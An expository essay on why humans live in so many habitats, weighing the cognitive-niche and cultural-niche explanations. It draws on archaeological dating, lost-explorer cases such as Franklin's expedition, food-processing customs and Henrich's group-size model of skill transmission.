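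In *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025) collected 479 dated layers from sites across Africa between 120,000 and 14,000 years old. They used climate simulations to estimate the temperature, rainfall and vegetation at each place when people were there. Then they compared a statistical model in which people always used the same conditions, so that their range changed only when the climate did, with a second model in which the conditions people used could also change. Recent sites are more likely to survive, so the team drew 100 random samples of layers spread evenly over time. The second model fitted clearly better in 91 of the samples, and in 95 with a different climate simulation.

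From about 70,000 years ago, people made increasing use of forests and deserts. This first expansion peaked around 50,000 years ago, when the lasting spread out of Africa began. A second expansion began about 29,000 years ago, and people came to occupy every African region and ecosystem.

These results are compatible with a much earlier settlement at Bété I. The data go back only 120,000 years, and a few groups may have lived in wet forest long before doing so became common. Hallett and colleagues had only two data points from tropical rainforest, so they had to group habitats into forest, savannah and desert. According to *Tropical forests in the deep human past*, African forests often formed a patchwork with grassland, so some of the sites Hallett's team counted as forest may have been fairly open.

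Outside Africa, there were several early arrivals before the lasting one. The table combines these dates with the African ones.

| Years ago | Where *Homo sapiens* was | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 210,000 to 80,000 | Europe, south-western Asia and China, in separate early movements | *Environmental conditions associated with initial northern expansion of anatomically modern humans* |
| 150,000 | Wet forest in West Africa | Ben Arous and colleagues |
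| From 70,000 | A growing share of Africa's forests and deserts | Hallett and colleagues |
| 45,000 | Australia | Boyd and colleagues |
| 45,000, perhaps 73,000 | Rainforest in Asia and Oceania | Ben Arous and colleagues |
| 40,000 | The latitude of Moscow | Boyd and colleagues |
| 30,000 | The Arctic Ocean | Boyd and colleagues |
| 13,000 | Nearly the southern tip of South America | Boyd and colleagues |

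The premise that humans have the widest range still holds, since no other hominin is known to have settled the Arctic coast or the Americas. But the gap between us and our relatives is narrower than it seemed in 2011, and it opened gradually.

### Did bigger brains come first?

Human brains and the human range did not grow at about the same time, as they should have if intelligence explains the range and brain size is even a rough guide to intelligence. Skulls from Dmanisi in Georgia, about 1.8 million years old, held brains of roughly 550 to 730 cubic centimetres, around half the size of ours, so hominins left Africa long before their brains were large. *Homo floresiensis* had a brain of only about 400 cubic centimetres, and *A Late Pleistocene archaic human tooth from Gua Dagang (Trader's Cave)* (Curnoe, Sauffi and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the species was still living in island Southeast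 Asia when *Homo sapiens* arrived.

A large brain may have been necessary for living almost everywhere, but it cannot have been enough. Skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco show that early *Homo sapiens* had brains within the modern size range about 300,000 years ago. That is some 230,000 years before the expansion that Hallett and colleagues found, and 270,000 years before people reached the Arctic Ocean. Neanderthal brains were also about as large as ours.

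One reply is that the organisation of the brain changed later than its size. Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz measured the inside of fossil skulls and reported in 2018 that the rounded shape of the modern brain appeared gradually, and was complete only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. This fits the dates of the expansion well. But a brain's shape is weak evidence of how well its owner could reason, and other evidence suggests that the important changes came earlier. In the University of Michigan's *Homo sapiens*, Stewart argues that most major cognitive advances had probably occurred by the time of the ancestor we shared with Neanderthals. Hallett and colleagues point out that complex weapons and symbolic behaviour also appeared in Africa well before the lasting spread into Eurasia, and they doubt that the spread's success depended on a sudden increase in cognitive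 capacity.

The fossil record is also very incomplete. *The shaping of human diversity* counts only a handful of African skulls from between 200,000 and 12,000 years ago. Hallett and colleagues could correct for the better survival of recent sites, but not for regions where nobody has dug. One trench in Côte d'Ivoire moved a date by 130,000 years, so others may show that the range widened soon after brains reached their modern size. New finds could also widen the known ranges of other hominins, as those at Baishiya did, which would make *Homo sapiens* look less exceptional.

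A third possibility is that the expansion simply took a long time. People cannot settle the Arctic before they have reached it, and a small population has little reason to leave good land. But distance alone doesn't explain the delay, since *Homo sapiens* had reached Europe by about 210,000 years ago. Those early groups did not last, and Hallett and colleagues note that they left little or no genetic trace in people living today.

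Crowding is a better explanation for the slow start. Families with plenty of room beside a good river have no reason to move into the desert. Once the riverbank is full, a newcomer may eat better at a poor waterhole with no neighbours. Ecologists call the general model the ideal free distribution, and Hallett and colleagues use it to explain why a growing population would spread into harder habitats. The population could spread this way without anyone becoming more intelligent. Hallett and colleagues caution, however, that a wider range of habitats is not itself evidence that the population grew.

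### A species of local specialists

Ecologists usually distinguish generalists, which eat many things and tolerate many conditions, from specialists, which do neither. Roberts and Stewart argue that *Homo sapiens* is both, a "generalist specialist". The species as a whole lives almost anywhere, but each of its populations, such as the foragers of mountain rainforests or the mammoth hunters of the far north, specialises in one habitat. Roberts and Stewart suggest that food sharing between unrelated people, long-distance exchange and inherited knowledge made this possible.

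If they are right, the human range mainly shows how well populations can build local expertise, not how many habitats one person could live in. Building that expertise depends partly on intelligence, but also on time and other people.

Roberts and Stewart also think this way of life was unique to *Homo sapiens*, but they accept that evidence of other hominins in extreme environments could disprove this. Such evidence now exists for the Denisovans in Tibet and *Homo erectus* in the Tanzanian semidesert, so it is hard to maintain that no other hominin could live in such places. Roberts and Stewart could still argue that only *Homo sapiens* occupied so many extremes at once, with a different way of life in each.

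DeSantis, Pardi and colleagues (2022) object in *Global long-term stability of individual dietary specialization in herbivorous mammals* that the pattern is common in other mammals. They measured forms of carbon that differ between trees and warm-season grasses, using 4,134 samples taken along the teeth of 318 plant-eating animals. An extinct horse species from Florida had a very broad diet overall, with carbon values that spanned 13.4 parts per thousand. But the average individual varied by only 1.1, so a typical horse kept to a narrow diet while its tooth was growing.

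This shows that a generalist species can consist of specialised individuals without human intelligence or culture. But the comparison is loose. The teeth record diet over months or a few years, and the horses came from one fossil site, while Roberts and Stewart discuss whole populations that live in different climates and get their food in quite different ways.

### Did changing climates make humans flexible?

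Richard Potts, a palaeoanthropologist at the Smithsonian Institution, has proposed that changing environments produce flexibility, through a process he calls variability selection. In a stable habitat, natural selection favours animals that suit it closely. If a habitat alternates between lake, grassland and near-desert over thousands of years, specialists do well in one phase and die out in the next. Lineages that can cope with all the phases survive, and flexibility builds up over many cycles.

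The early toolmakers at Oldupai, who stayed through one change of landscape after another, fit this idea well, but the climate simulation by Timmermann and colleagues fits it less well. Between two and one million years ago, early African *Homo* lived mainly where the climate varied little over the long cycles caused by changes in the Earth's orbit. The range of environments widened later, through migration. *Homo heidelbergensis*, which appeared a little under 900,000 years ago, spread into places where plant growth ranged from almost nothing to more than 600 grams of carbon per square metre a year, while its predecessors had mostly kept to places with 200 to 380. Timmermann and colleagues suggest a feedback in which migration forced hominins to acquire new skills, which let them migrate further. If so, a wide range would be partly a cause of adaptability.

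Another version combines instability with stability. *150,000-year palaeoclimate record from northern Ethiopia* uses sediment from Lake Tana to identify four stable wet periods that could have helped people spread. The longest, from about 125,000 to 93,000 years ago, followed an abrupt end to a period of variable climate. In this account, instability selected for versatile people, and the stable wet periods that followed let them expand. But the climate changed so often that some change will precede almost any migration, so a match in the dates is weak evidence if both instability and stability can explain a dispersal.

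Even if Potts is right that variable climates favoured flexibility, that flexibility need not have been general intelligence. A varied diet, a body that tolerates heat and cold, or a habit of copying successful neighbours would also have helped.

### Why one species is not enough

We can't tell from humans alone which trait lets us live in more places than chimpanzees. We have large brains, but we also have language, skilled hands, long childhoods, cooking, cooperation between strangers and cumulative culture. Any one of these, or any combination of them, could be the reason.

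To separate the effects of intelligence from those of language and culture, a biologist would want a species that reasons like a human but has no language or inherited technology, and another that has human culture but reasons like a monkey. Neither exists. Other hominins add a few cases, but no one can test their reasoning. They also aren't independent cases, because they were close relatives who shared many of our traits.

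A better comparison is *Homo sapiens* before and after 70,000 years ago. Brain size and many other features of the body changed little, but the range became much wider. Something else must have contributed, perhaps brain organisation, population size, climate or knowledge passed down from earlier generations. We cannot determine which from the archaeological dates alone.

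## Can people survive in an unfamiliar habitat by intelligence alone?

In the best-known cases, people who arrived in a harsh habitat without local knowledge either died or survived with help from those who lived there. These cases bear on the dispute between the cognitive niche and cultural niche hypotheses because a stranded explorer has a normal human brain but lacks the know-how that local people learn from earlier generations.

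### What the cognitive niche claims

Pinker took the idea of the cognitive niche from John Tooby and Irven DeVore, who proposed it in 1987. Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides later described the mental abilities it would require. *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (Cosmides and Tooby, 2001) distinguishes two meanings of intelligence. A "dedicated intelligence" solves a fixed set of problems that natural selection designed it to solve. Desert ants, for example, wander far for food and then walk straight home across ground with few landmarks. Evolution can build in only facts that held across most of a species' range for many generations, so an ant's skill is no use for anything else.

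"Improvisational intelligence" is the ability to solve new problems within a lifetime, using facts that may be true only in one place or one season. Barrett, Cosmides and Tooby (2007), in *The Hominid Entry into the Cognitive Niche*, illustrate it by comparing a bison with a hunter of the !Kung San in southern Africa. The bison finds grass with abilities all bison share. The hunter tips his arrows with a poison that comes only from the larvae of one local beetle species. Most humans have never seen the beetle, and many don't hunt at all, so evolution cannot have prepared anyone for this method.

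Local facts also mislead anyone who applies them in the wrong place. A hunter who makes arrow poison from the wrong beetle, or from the right one at the wrong stage of life, has a harmless arrow. Barrett and colleagues think humans therefore evolved ways to track when information holds, such as "if" reasoning, degrees of belief and the ability to imagine an outcome without acting on it. They also think improvisation depends on many specialized intelligences, for objects, tools, living things and other people, because a mind without any built-in assumptions would have too many possibilities to consider.

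Barrett and colleagues argue that hunters rely partly on what other people have learned. Learning about local conditions takes a lot of effort, and in their account culture makes it feasible by spreading the effort behind each discovery over many people and generations. Language and the ability to infer what other people know and want make sharing knowledge even easier.

The poisoned arrow is weaker evidence for improvisation than it looks, however, because the hunter probably learned the method from older hunters. Barrett and colleagues write as if he had combined the facts himself. One person may once have reasoned out the method, or several may have come across parts of it by accident. Pinker cites data with the same ambiguity. Among hunter-gatherers, men do not produce as much food as they eat until they are 18, and their output peaks at 32. This suggests that hunting requires a great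 deal of knowledge, but it does not show how much of that knowledge each man discovered for himself.

Boyd and colleagues think that no individual is nearly intelligent enough to discover all the knowledge needed to live in even one habitat. The two views lead to different predictions about how well people understand their technology. If people invent local technology through improvisational intelligence, the inventors should know why it works and be able to pass that understanding on. If technology improves gradually as people copy one another, many of its users may not know why it works.

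### One winter on King William Island

Boyd and colleagues ask readers to imagine being alone on a beach on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in November. Winter temperatures average between −25 °C and −35 °C. The Central Inuit, including the Netsilik of King William Island, survived there with equipment they made almost entirely from animals, stone, driftwood and snow.

The Inuit made their winter clothes from caribou skins, because the hairs contain air and insulate better than the fur of seals or polar bears. The skins had to come from animals killed in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness. The Inuit stretched, scraped and moistened each hide repeatedly to soften it. They cut the parka in a bell shape that held in warm air but let moisture escape when the wearer threw back the hood. Women sewed the pieces with sinew thread, using bone needles so fine that the holes were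 narrower than the thread. Winter footwear had five layers, and a special double stitch kept out water.

The Central Inuit wintered on the sea ice in snow houses about three metres high, which they built from blocks cut with a serrated bone knife. The entrance tunnel was lower than the main room, and its small doors reduced heat loss. Skins hung inside the walls kept the warm air away from the snow, so the room could reach 10 to 20 °C while the walls stayed near freezing. There were no trees, so the Inuit burned seal fat on a moss wick in lamps carved from soapstone, which they also used to cook and to melt ice for drinking water.

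They hunted seals for food and fuel. Each seal keeps several breathing holes open in the ice, so a group of hunters would watch as many holes as possible. A hunter smelled a hole to check that it was still in use, felt the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler, and covered most of the opening with snow. He laid a bit of down across the gap, then stood motionless in the dark, sometimes for hours. When a seal came up to breathe, the down moved and he drove his harpoon through the hole. The head came off the shaft but stayed tied to a line, which he held until the seal tired.

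These skills depend on one another. A hunter cannot stand still for hours without good clothes, and a family cannot get water without seal fat to melt the ice. The clothes are made from caribou killed months earlier, which required a bow powerful enough to shoot from a distance. Most woods available to the Inuit made poor bows, so they built short ones with complicated curves and strengthened the back with sinew. They lashed the sinew on because glue would probably have failed in the cold and damp. A newcomer who arrives in November has missed the season for making a parka, however quickly they can reason.

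The Inuit may have worked out some of these solutions by reasoning. Someone who knows that warm air rises, for example, can see the advantage of a low entrance. But a newcomer has to solve dozens of such problems before making a serious mistake, while the Inuit had many generations to solve them.

### The lost explorers

The most famous newcomers to King William Island were the men of Sir John Franklin's British naval expedition, which left England in May 1845 to complete a sea route from the Atlantic to the Pacific. *Franklin expedition lead exposure* (Swanston, Varney and colleagues, 2018) gives the chronology. After five men went home from Greenland, 129 continued in two ships. Three died during the first winter. In September 1846 the ships became stuck in the ice off the island's north-west coast. They remained there for 19 months, during which another 21 men died, including Franklin.

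The remaining 105 men abandoned the ships in April 1848 and headed south on foot. According to *Finding the dead* (Stenton, 2018), they planned to walk about 400 kilometres to the Back River. All of them died, and searchers have found their remains at 35 places along the route. Yet the Netsilik had lived on the island for almost a thousand years. Boyd and colleagues take this to show that the British lacked local knowledge, since they had the same natural intelligence as the Inuit and roughly two years to use it.

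The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage sled dogs. Everyone in his party survived both winters, and they then completed the route Franklin had been looking for. One man died of an illness in 1906, after they had left the island.

Boyd and colleagues point to the expedition of Robert O'Hara Burke and William John Wills as a similar case in the Australian desert. In 1861 Burke, Wills and John King returned from the north coast to their depot at Cooper Creek and found that the men waiting there had left that same day. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, an aquatic fern. The explorers learned to gather and grind nardoo themselves, but they grew weaker even though they ate large amounts of it, probably because they did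 not prepare it as the Yandruwandha did to remove an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills died. King went to live with the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a search party arrived.

A lack of local knowledge is dangerous in rainforests as well as in deserts and on ice. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes an American expedition through the rainforest of the Darién, in Panama. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain and 26 other men set out to survey a canal route, against the advice of the local Cuna people. They soon ran short of food, and after their only fishhook broke, they could not make hooks, spears or canoes of the kind the Cuna used. They tried to signal to each other with gunshots, but the high-pitched sound did not carry through the forest as Cuna drums did. Several plants and animals made them ill, including a deadly toad. Most of them stayed alive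 on palm nuts, whose acid damaged their teeth. Six men died before a British party with Cuna guides rescued the other 21.

### Did ignorance kill them?

Franklin's expedition is a poor comparison with Amundsen's because the two differed in many other ways. Amundsen had only six companions, according to the Fram Museum's *The Gjøa Expedition (1903-1906)*, while Franklin's survivors set out as a party of 105. Boyd and colleagues describe the region as unproductive even by Arctic standards, but also describe the island as rich in animals. Central Inuit groups were small, and their winter hunting method required several hunters and many seal holes. Even 105 well-trained hunters might not have been able to feed themselves if they had stayed together.

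Amundsen also had plenty of supplies. According to Canadian Geographic, the Norwegians gave the Inuit knives, needles, matches and, when the Inuit needed it, food. Since the party had food to give away, its survival did not depend on becoming good at seal hunting. Netsilik teaching made Amundsen's men much warmer and more mobile, but his voyage does not show what would have happened to them without it.

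Nobody knows how hard Franklin's men tried to learn Inuit methods, because no detailed records of the expedition have survived. *Going native in the north* (2009) challenges the common belief that British prejudice stopped them from using those methods. They brought three years' worth of food and spent most of their time near the island living on their ships, so they may not have tried to live like the Inuit until they were weak and short of supplies. If so, they were not trying and failing for the whole two years that Boyd and colleagues mention.

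Lead poisoning might also explain their failure. If it had damaged the men's brains, we could learn little from their deaths about what healthy, intelligent people can do. Earlier researchers found high levels of lead in some of the bodies and blamed the solder in the food tins. Swanston and colleagues used X-rays to map lead within bones and teeth. Lead was no more widespread in the bones of men who lived until the ships reached King William Island than in those of men who died in the first winter. The crew also didn't seem unusually exposed compared with sailors in a naval cemetery in Antigua. That comparison included only two Antiguan bone samples, but it makes lead an unlikely main cause.

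Scurvy, the disease caused by a lack of vitamin C, is harder to exclude. An earlier analysis found no sign of it in the bones, but the new bone that indicates scurvy forms only when a patient recovers, so the men could have had it until they died without leaving any trace. Even if scurvy killed them, inherited knowledge would still be relevant, because the Inuit got vitamin C from fresh and often raw meat long before vitamins were discovered.

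The other expeditions are also hard to interpret. Burke and Wills missed the depot party by hours. Strain's men were lost for only weeks, so they had little time to learn, and more than three-quarters of them survived. Henrich thinks that small-brained monkeys brought from elsewhere would have survived better than humans in the Darién. This is a reasonable guess, since monkeys ordinarily eat fruit and leaves, but nobody has tested it.

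Disasters also make better stories than uneventful journeys. Boyd and colleagues say that European explorers have repeated this experiment many times, but they describe only Franklin's case in detail. A proper test would list all the parties that entered unfamiliar country, including those that got by without incident, and compare those with and without local teachers. The known cases show that intelligent people can starve where others live well, but not how often this happens.

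### People who survived without teachers

Some people have survived in harsh places with nobody to teach them how. In 1743, four Russian hunters went ashore on an uninhabited island in Svalbard, in the high Arctic, and their ship disappeared. According to Pierre Louis Le Roy, a scholar who published their story in 1766, they had a musket with enough powder for twelve shots, an axe, a knife and a little flour. They killed twelve reindeer. Then they forged spearheads from iron in driftwood, killed a polar bear and used its tendons to string a bow. Their first clay lamp leaked melted fat, so they fired another until it was red hot and sealed it with boiled flour. One man died of scurvy, but a ship rescued the other three after six years.

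The hunters improvised, and the lamp is a good example of reasoning about causes. But they also brought useful knowledge from the White Sea coast of northern Russia, where people had long experience of cold, hunting and scurvy. They also had a hut that earlier Russian visitors had built, which the men had gone ashore to look for.

Ada Blackjack, an Iñupiaq woman from Alaska who had attended a mission school, knew little about hunting when she joined an expedition to Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, as its seamstress in 1921. When supplies ran low, three of the four men left to get help and never returned. The remaining man was too ill with scurvy to hunt. Blackjack had rifles, traps and sewing skills, but she had to teach herself to shoot and to trap foxes. After the sick man died, she lived alone for about two months until a ship arrived in August 1923.

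These cases disprove the strongest claim, that nobody can survive in an unfamiliar habitat without local help. But they do not show that individuals can invent a way of life like the Central Inuit's, because the survivors used guns and metal that other societies had made and only had to stay alive until a ship came. A lasting population must also raise children, replace worn-out tools and survive occasional severe winters.

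The first people to reach Australia and the Americas founded lasting populations with no one there to teach them, which is the best counterargument to the stories of lost explorers. But those settlers could move gradually, use what they had learned in similar country nearby, and retreat if they failed. Their descendants had many generations to adapt old methods, whereas a British sailor stranded in the Arctic had to adapt all at once.

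### Practices that work without an explanation

Bitter manioc, a root that feeds many people in the tropics, contains compounds that release cyanide. Pinker considers removing poisons from plants an achievement of human reasoning. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), Henrich uses manioc to argue that such reasoning would often mislead people.

The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the root, then wash it to separate the fibre and starch from the liquid. They boil the liquid before drinking it, and leave the fibre and starch for about two more days before baking them. Suppose a sensible young woman tests whether all this is necessary by only boiling the root. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but it leaves some of the poison, and the damage may appear only after years. She would wrongly conclude that the food is safe and that she can save hours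 of work every day, while a neighbour who keeps to her mother's method stays healthy.

When Portuguese traders took manioc to Africa, they did not bring the complete method for detoxifying it, and chronic cyanide poisoning still occurs there. Europeans likewise adopted maize without the wood ash that traditional cooks in the Americas add to it. The ash releases the vitamin niacin, which prevents the disease pellagra. Henrich reports that when researchers asked cooks why they added ash, they said it was just their custom and was not necessary. In the eighteenth century, physicians in Europe began to describe pellagra among the poor. Scientists identified the missing vitamin only in 1937, so people did eventually find the answer by reasoning, but they needed laboratories and about two hundred years.

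Boyd and colleagues give another example from Fiji, where women avoid certain fish while pregnant or breastfeeding. These taboos cover the species most likely to contain dangerous toxins, and they reduce poisoning. The women agree about which fish to avoid but give quite different reasons. They mostly learn the rules from respected women and share little other information about them.

Another example, the use of chillies in meat dishes, now looks weaker. Boyd and colleagues say that chillies probably protected people from germs in their food, although cooks did not know this and children have to learn to like the burn. Bromham, Skeels and colleagues (2021) analysed more than 33,000 recipes from 70 cuisines and found little evidence that people in hot countries use more spice to avoid infection, which suggests that a practice can look cleverly adapted mainly because someone has thought of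 a benefit for it.

What people know about a practice today is also an unreliable guide to how it began, because earlier cooks may have understood a reason that present-day cooks have forgotten. Some of the reasoning is easy. Raw bitter manioc tastes unpleasant and quickly makes people ill, so anyone could infer that washing and cooking it help. The later steps, which prevent slow poisoning, are much harder to explain this way.

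Boyd and colleagues accept that copying without understanding has a drawback. People who trust custom over their own judgement also pick up useless customs, and harmful ones if the harm is not too obvious. This could be serious in a new habitat, where a rule that kept people safe in the old one may no longer apply.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had people improve a tool in the laboratory and tested what they understood about it. Each participant was given a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each spoke, and tried to make it roll down a sloping track as fast as possible. A wheel turns more easily when the weights are close to its centre, but it starts faster if they are placed so that gravity gives it an initial push. The best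 arrangement balances these two effects.

The participants formed chains of five. Each person had five attempts, and the next person saw the wheel arrangements and speeds from the last two. To test their understanding, participants then looked at pairs of wheels and predicted which would be faster. Across 14 chains, the wheels became faster from one person to the next, but the predictions did not become more accurate.

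In another 14 chains, participants could also pass on a written theory, but this did not speed up progress. Most theories mentioned only one of the two factors, and people who received such a theory tended to explore arrangements that fitted it. They learned more about that factor but less about the other.

In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the experiment. The wheels improved again, but this time so did the participants' understanding. The researchers argue that people don't simply keep whatever works, but also reason about the good wheels they see. Together, the two studies suggest that a tool can improve without better understanding, but that understanding often improves too.

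The task was also unusually well suited to trial and error. The experimenters had already built the wheel and decided what could move, and every attempt produced an exact speed within seconds. A bowmaker has far more choices and gets much less reliable feedback. This makes bowmaking harder to understand, as supporters of the cultural niche say, but it also makes blind trial and error less efficient. Real bowmakers seem to have a partial understanding of their bows. Harris, Boyd and Wood (2021) questioned Hadza foragers in Tanzania about the mechanics of their bows and found that they understood some of the relevant causes but not others.

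Experiments with children suggest that people will copy what they do not understand. In the studies that Boyd and colleagues review, children who watch an adult open a puzzle box copy every step, including the plainly unnecessary ones. Chimpanzees mostly skip those steps and so open the box more efficiently. But copying every step would be very useful when preparing manioc, because people may not know which steps are necessary.

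### Why copying must do more than save effort

Barrett and colleagues say that culture helps because it makes information easier to acquire. Boyd and colleagues reply that this alone would not make a population any better at adapting.

Suppose a hunter who works out the right technique for himself gains 10 units of food but uses 4 during the search, which leaves him with 6. The wrong technique gains nothing. A hunter who copies doesn't have to search. While copiers are rare, almost everyone they copy has checked the technique recently, so they gain nearly 10 and copying spreads. Once most people are copying, many of them copy someone who also copied, and the technique may be out of date because conditions have changed. Copying keeps spreading until a copier has only a 60% chance of being right. Copiers then average 6 as well, so everyone is as well off as when nobody copied.

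Copying benefits the whole population only if it helps people find or keep better techniques. People might rely on their own observations when these are clear and copy others when they are not. If one hunter happens to see ice of a certain colour give way, others can learn from that hunter that such ice is dangerous. People can also make a small change to a good bow, which is much easier than designing one from nothing, and their children can then start with the improved version.

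Finally, they can copy whoever does best. Suppose your uncle's bow shoots farther than yours because of the way he plaits the sinew. If you copy the plaiting, the thickness and the taper, you get the benefit even if you don't know which one mattered. According to Boyd and colleagues, people who combine features from several successful teachers can produce a complex tool with no intelligence except what they need to tell good teachers from bad ones. That may still take a lot of intelligence, because a person has to decide whose success is relevant, whether it was luck and whether the same method would work elsewhere.

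### Is learning from others a form of intelligence?

Amundsen's decision to seek out the Netsilik was itself intelligent. He recognised that they knew things he did not, found ways to communicate with them and worked out which of their skills would be useful on later journeys. General intelligence, in the broad sense, includes the capacity to learn, whether alone or from others. Cosmides and Tooby include culture and language in the cognitive niche for this reason. In their view, a child who learns a skill must infer what the teacher has in mind, which is mentally demanding.

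This reply has some force, and it narrows the disagreement. Both sides think that people need special mental abilities and other people's knowledge to live as humans do. They disagree mainly about whether reasoning about causes matters more than copying accurately, choosing good teachers and trusting custom even when it seems pointless.

A 2007 study of children and apes by Herrmann and colleagues suggests that social abilities, more than general intelligence, set humans apart from other apes, at least early in life. The children scored about 74% on the social tasks, roughly double the score of the chimpanzees or the orangutans. On the physical tasks, the children and chimpanzees both scored about 68%, and the orangutans about 59%. If human intelligence were just a more powerful version of ape intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task.

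However, the experimenters were human, so the apes, unlike the children, had to learn from another species. This may explain some of the apes' disadvantage in the social tasks.

If social learning counts as intelligence, then intelligence can still explain why humans live in so many habitats. But an agent could become much better at solving problems alone and gain little of the human advantage, which depends on having people worth learning from. Burke and Wills had such people nearby but learned only part of what they needed to know about nardoo.

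It is also unclear whether great intelligence had to come before cumulative culture. *The origins of human cumulative culture* notes that other species have, to a lesser degree, most of the abilities that researchers once used to explain human culture, such as teaching and some understanding of other minds. Henrich proposes that a change in ecological conditions allowed culture to start accumulating in an ancestor with no special genetic advantage, and that the growing stock of knowledge then favoured larger brains that could store and use it. Barrett and colleagues instead think that improvisational intelligence and the mechanisms for passing on culture evolved together. In either case, someone had to produce the improvements that others copied, and more intelligent people may have done so more often.

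The stories of lost explorers cannot settle this question, because Franklin's crew, Amundsen's crew and the Netsilik were, as far as anyone knows, equally intelligent. Their different fates show that human intelligence is not always enough to survive in the Arctic, but they don't show whether a much more intelligent newcomer would have survived, or whether a less intelligent species could have lived there with Netsilik teachers.

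## How much of human adaptability lies in technology and in the group that maintains it?

People in a hot desert can change their behaviour, by resting through midday and travelling at night, and they can also change their conditions, by putting up a tent. Both widen the range of environments humans can live in. But a tent also shades people who could never have made one, so a group can live well in a desert even if few of its members could have worked out how.

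### Taking a mild climate into a harsh one

*The Extended Evolutionary Synthesis and Distributed Adaptation in the Genus Homo* (Stock, Will and Wells, 2023) describes culture as a buffer that protects the body by creating small, mild environments inside a harsh one. Clothing traps warm air against the skin. A fire adds heat and light, and a shelter keeps the warmth in, as the snow houses of the Central Inuit did.

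The number of environments that humans occupy therefore depends partly on whether we measure temperature in the open air or next to the skin. Winter air is far colder in an Inuit camp than in a Yanomamö camp in the Amazon, but the air under an Inuit parka is much closer to the Amazon's temperature. People can live in the Arctic partly because their clothing keeps out the cold, but they have to get the fur and fat they need from the Arctic itself, so the technology that makes the two places feel alike has to be different in each.

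Changing one's surroundings doesn't require human intelligence. Stock and colleagues note that all organisms do it to some extent, and beavers build warm lodges, presumably without understanding insulation. But beavers build much the same lodge everywhere, whereas people have built with snow, palm leaves and, about 18,000 years ago in what is now Ukraine, mammoth bones.

### When people began to sew

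Skins and fur rot, so archaeologists mostly infer early clothing from indirect evidence. Clothing lice, for example, lay their eggs in garments, so they could not have evolved before people wore clothes regularly. In 2011 Melissa Toups and colleagues used genetic differences between clothing lice and head lice to estimate that the two had separated by 83,000 years ago, and perhaps as early as 170,000 years ago. Bone tools from Contrebandiers Cave in Morocco, 90,000 to 120,000 years old, have shapes and wear that suggest people used them to work leather and fur.

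On the northern Eurasian steppe, temperatures fell to −20 °C for months at a time, according to Boyd and colleagues. A hunter there needed sleeves and leggings that stayed closed while he moved, unlike someone sitting still out of the wind, for whom a loose cloak is enough. The oldest known eyed needles come from Siberia and are at least 40,000 years old. Fitted clothing is probably older, because people can sew hides without eyed needles by punching holes with a pointed bone awl and pushing the thread through. Ian Gilligan and colleagues argued in 2024 that eyed needles made finer sewing possible, including layers of underclothing and decoration. At Sunghir in Russia, people buried about 34,000 years ago lay under thousands of ivory beads, in rows that suggest the beads had been sewn onto clothes.

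If the Moroccan tools were for clothing, people were making clothes some 60,000 years or more before they reached the Arctic Ocean. Much of what they still needed was probably a long series of improvements in cutting, layering and stitching.

### Harsher places, more elaborate tools

The anthropologist William Oswalt measured the complexity of foragers' hunting and gathering equipment by counting the different parts in each tool. A sharpened stick has one part, while a harpoon with a shaft, a detachable head and a line has at least three. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) summarises Oswalt's comparison of 23 groups, in which Arctic foragers had the most complex equipment, followed by temperate and subarctic groups, while desert and tropical groups had the simplest.

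One explanation for why some toolkits are more complex than others is risk. A hunter who loses a seal in midwinter may find nothing else to eat for days, so a harpoon head that stays in the animal is worth a lot of work, whereas a forager who misses a monkey in a rich forest can dig up roots instead. *Tool use as adaptation* describes a study of North American hunter-gatherers that found evidence for this. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that in several surveys of hunter-gatherers, risk predicted toolkit complexity better than population density did.

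Needing equipment is not enough to make people invent it, although these correlations may suggest that it is. The men of the Franklin expedition badly needed Inuit equipment, such as parkas, but did not produce it. The correlations could also arise because groups without elaborate tools died out in the Arctic or never settled there, leaving only well-equipped groups for anthropologists to visit.

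### Henrich's model of skill and group size

Henrich asked what a group needs in order to keep a difficult skill. Suppose everyone in a group makes fishing nets, and a number *z* measures how good each person is at it. In each generation, every learner tries to copy the best net-maker. Most end up worse than she is, but a few do better through luck or experiment. Whether the group improves depends on how far above average she was and how far the learners typically fall short of her.

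Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. β measures its spread, and is large when learners who watch the same expert make very different nets. In a group of N people, the most skilled person is expected to be β ln N above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. The best of 1,000 people is 6.9β above the average, and doubling the group adds only 0.7β.

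A learner's most likely result is α below the expert's skill. The few who do very well pull the average up by εβ, where ε is a constant of about 0.577, so the average learner falls short of the expert by α − εβ. Subtracting this loss from the expert's lead gives the change in the group's average skill from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = β ln N − (α − εβ) = −α + β(ε + ln N)

For example, if β is 1 and α is 6, the average learner ends up 5.4 units below the best net-maker. In a group of 1,000, the best net-maker was 6.9 units above the old average, so the average rises by 1.5. In a group of 100, she was only 4.6 units above it, so the average falls by 0.8.

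The average stays the same when the number of learners is N* = exp(α/β − ε). The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to pass on, and each one-unit increase in it multiplies N* by about 2.7. The table compares a group of 4,000 learners with one of 800, which is one of Henrich's estimates for Tasmania when Europeans arrived.

| α/β | Learners needed to break even | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
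|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.9β | +1.3β |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9β | +0.3β |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9β | −0.7β |

If the group shrinks from 4,000 learners to 800, it loses the hardest skill but keeps improving at the two easier ones, even though nobody has become less intelligent. Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities, and he suggests that Neanderthals may have had simpler technology because their groups were smaller or less connected, not because their brains were worse.

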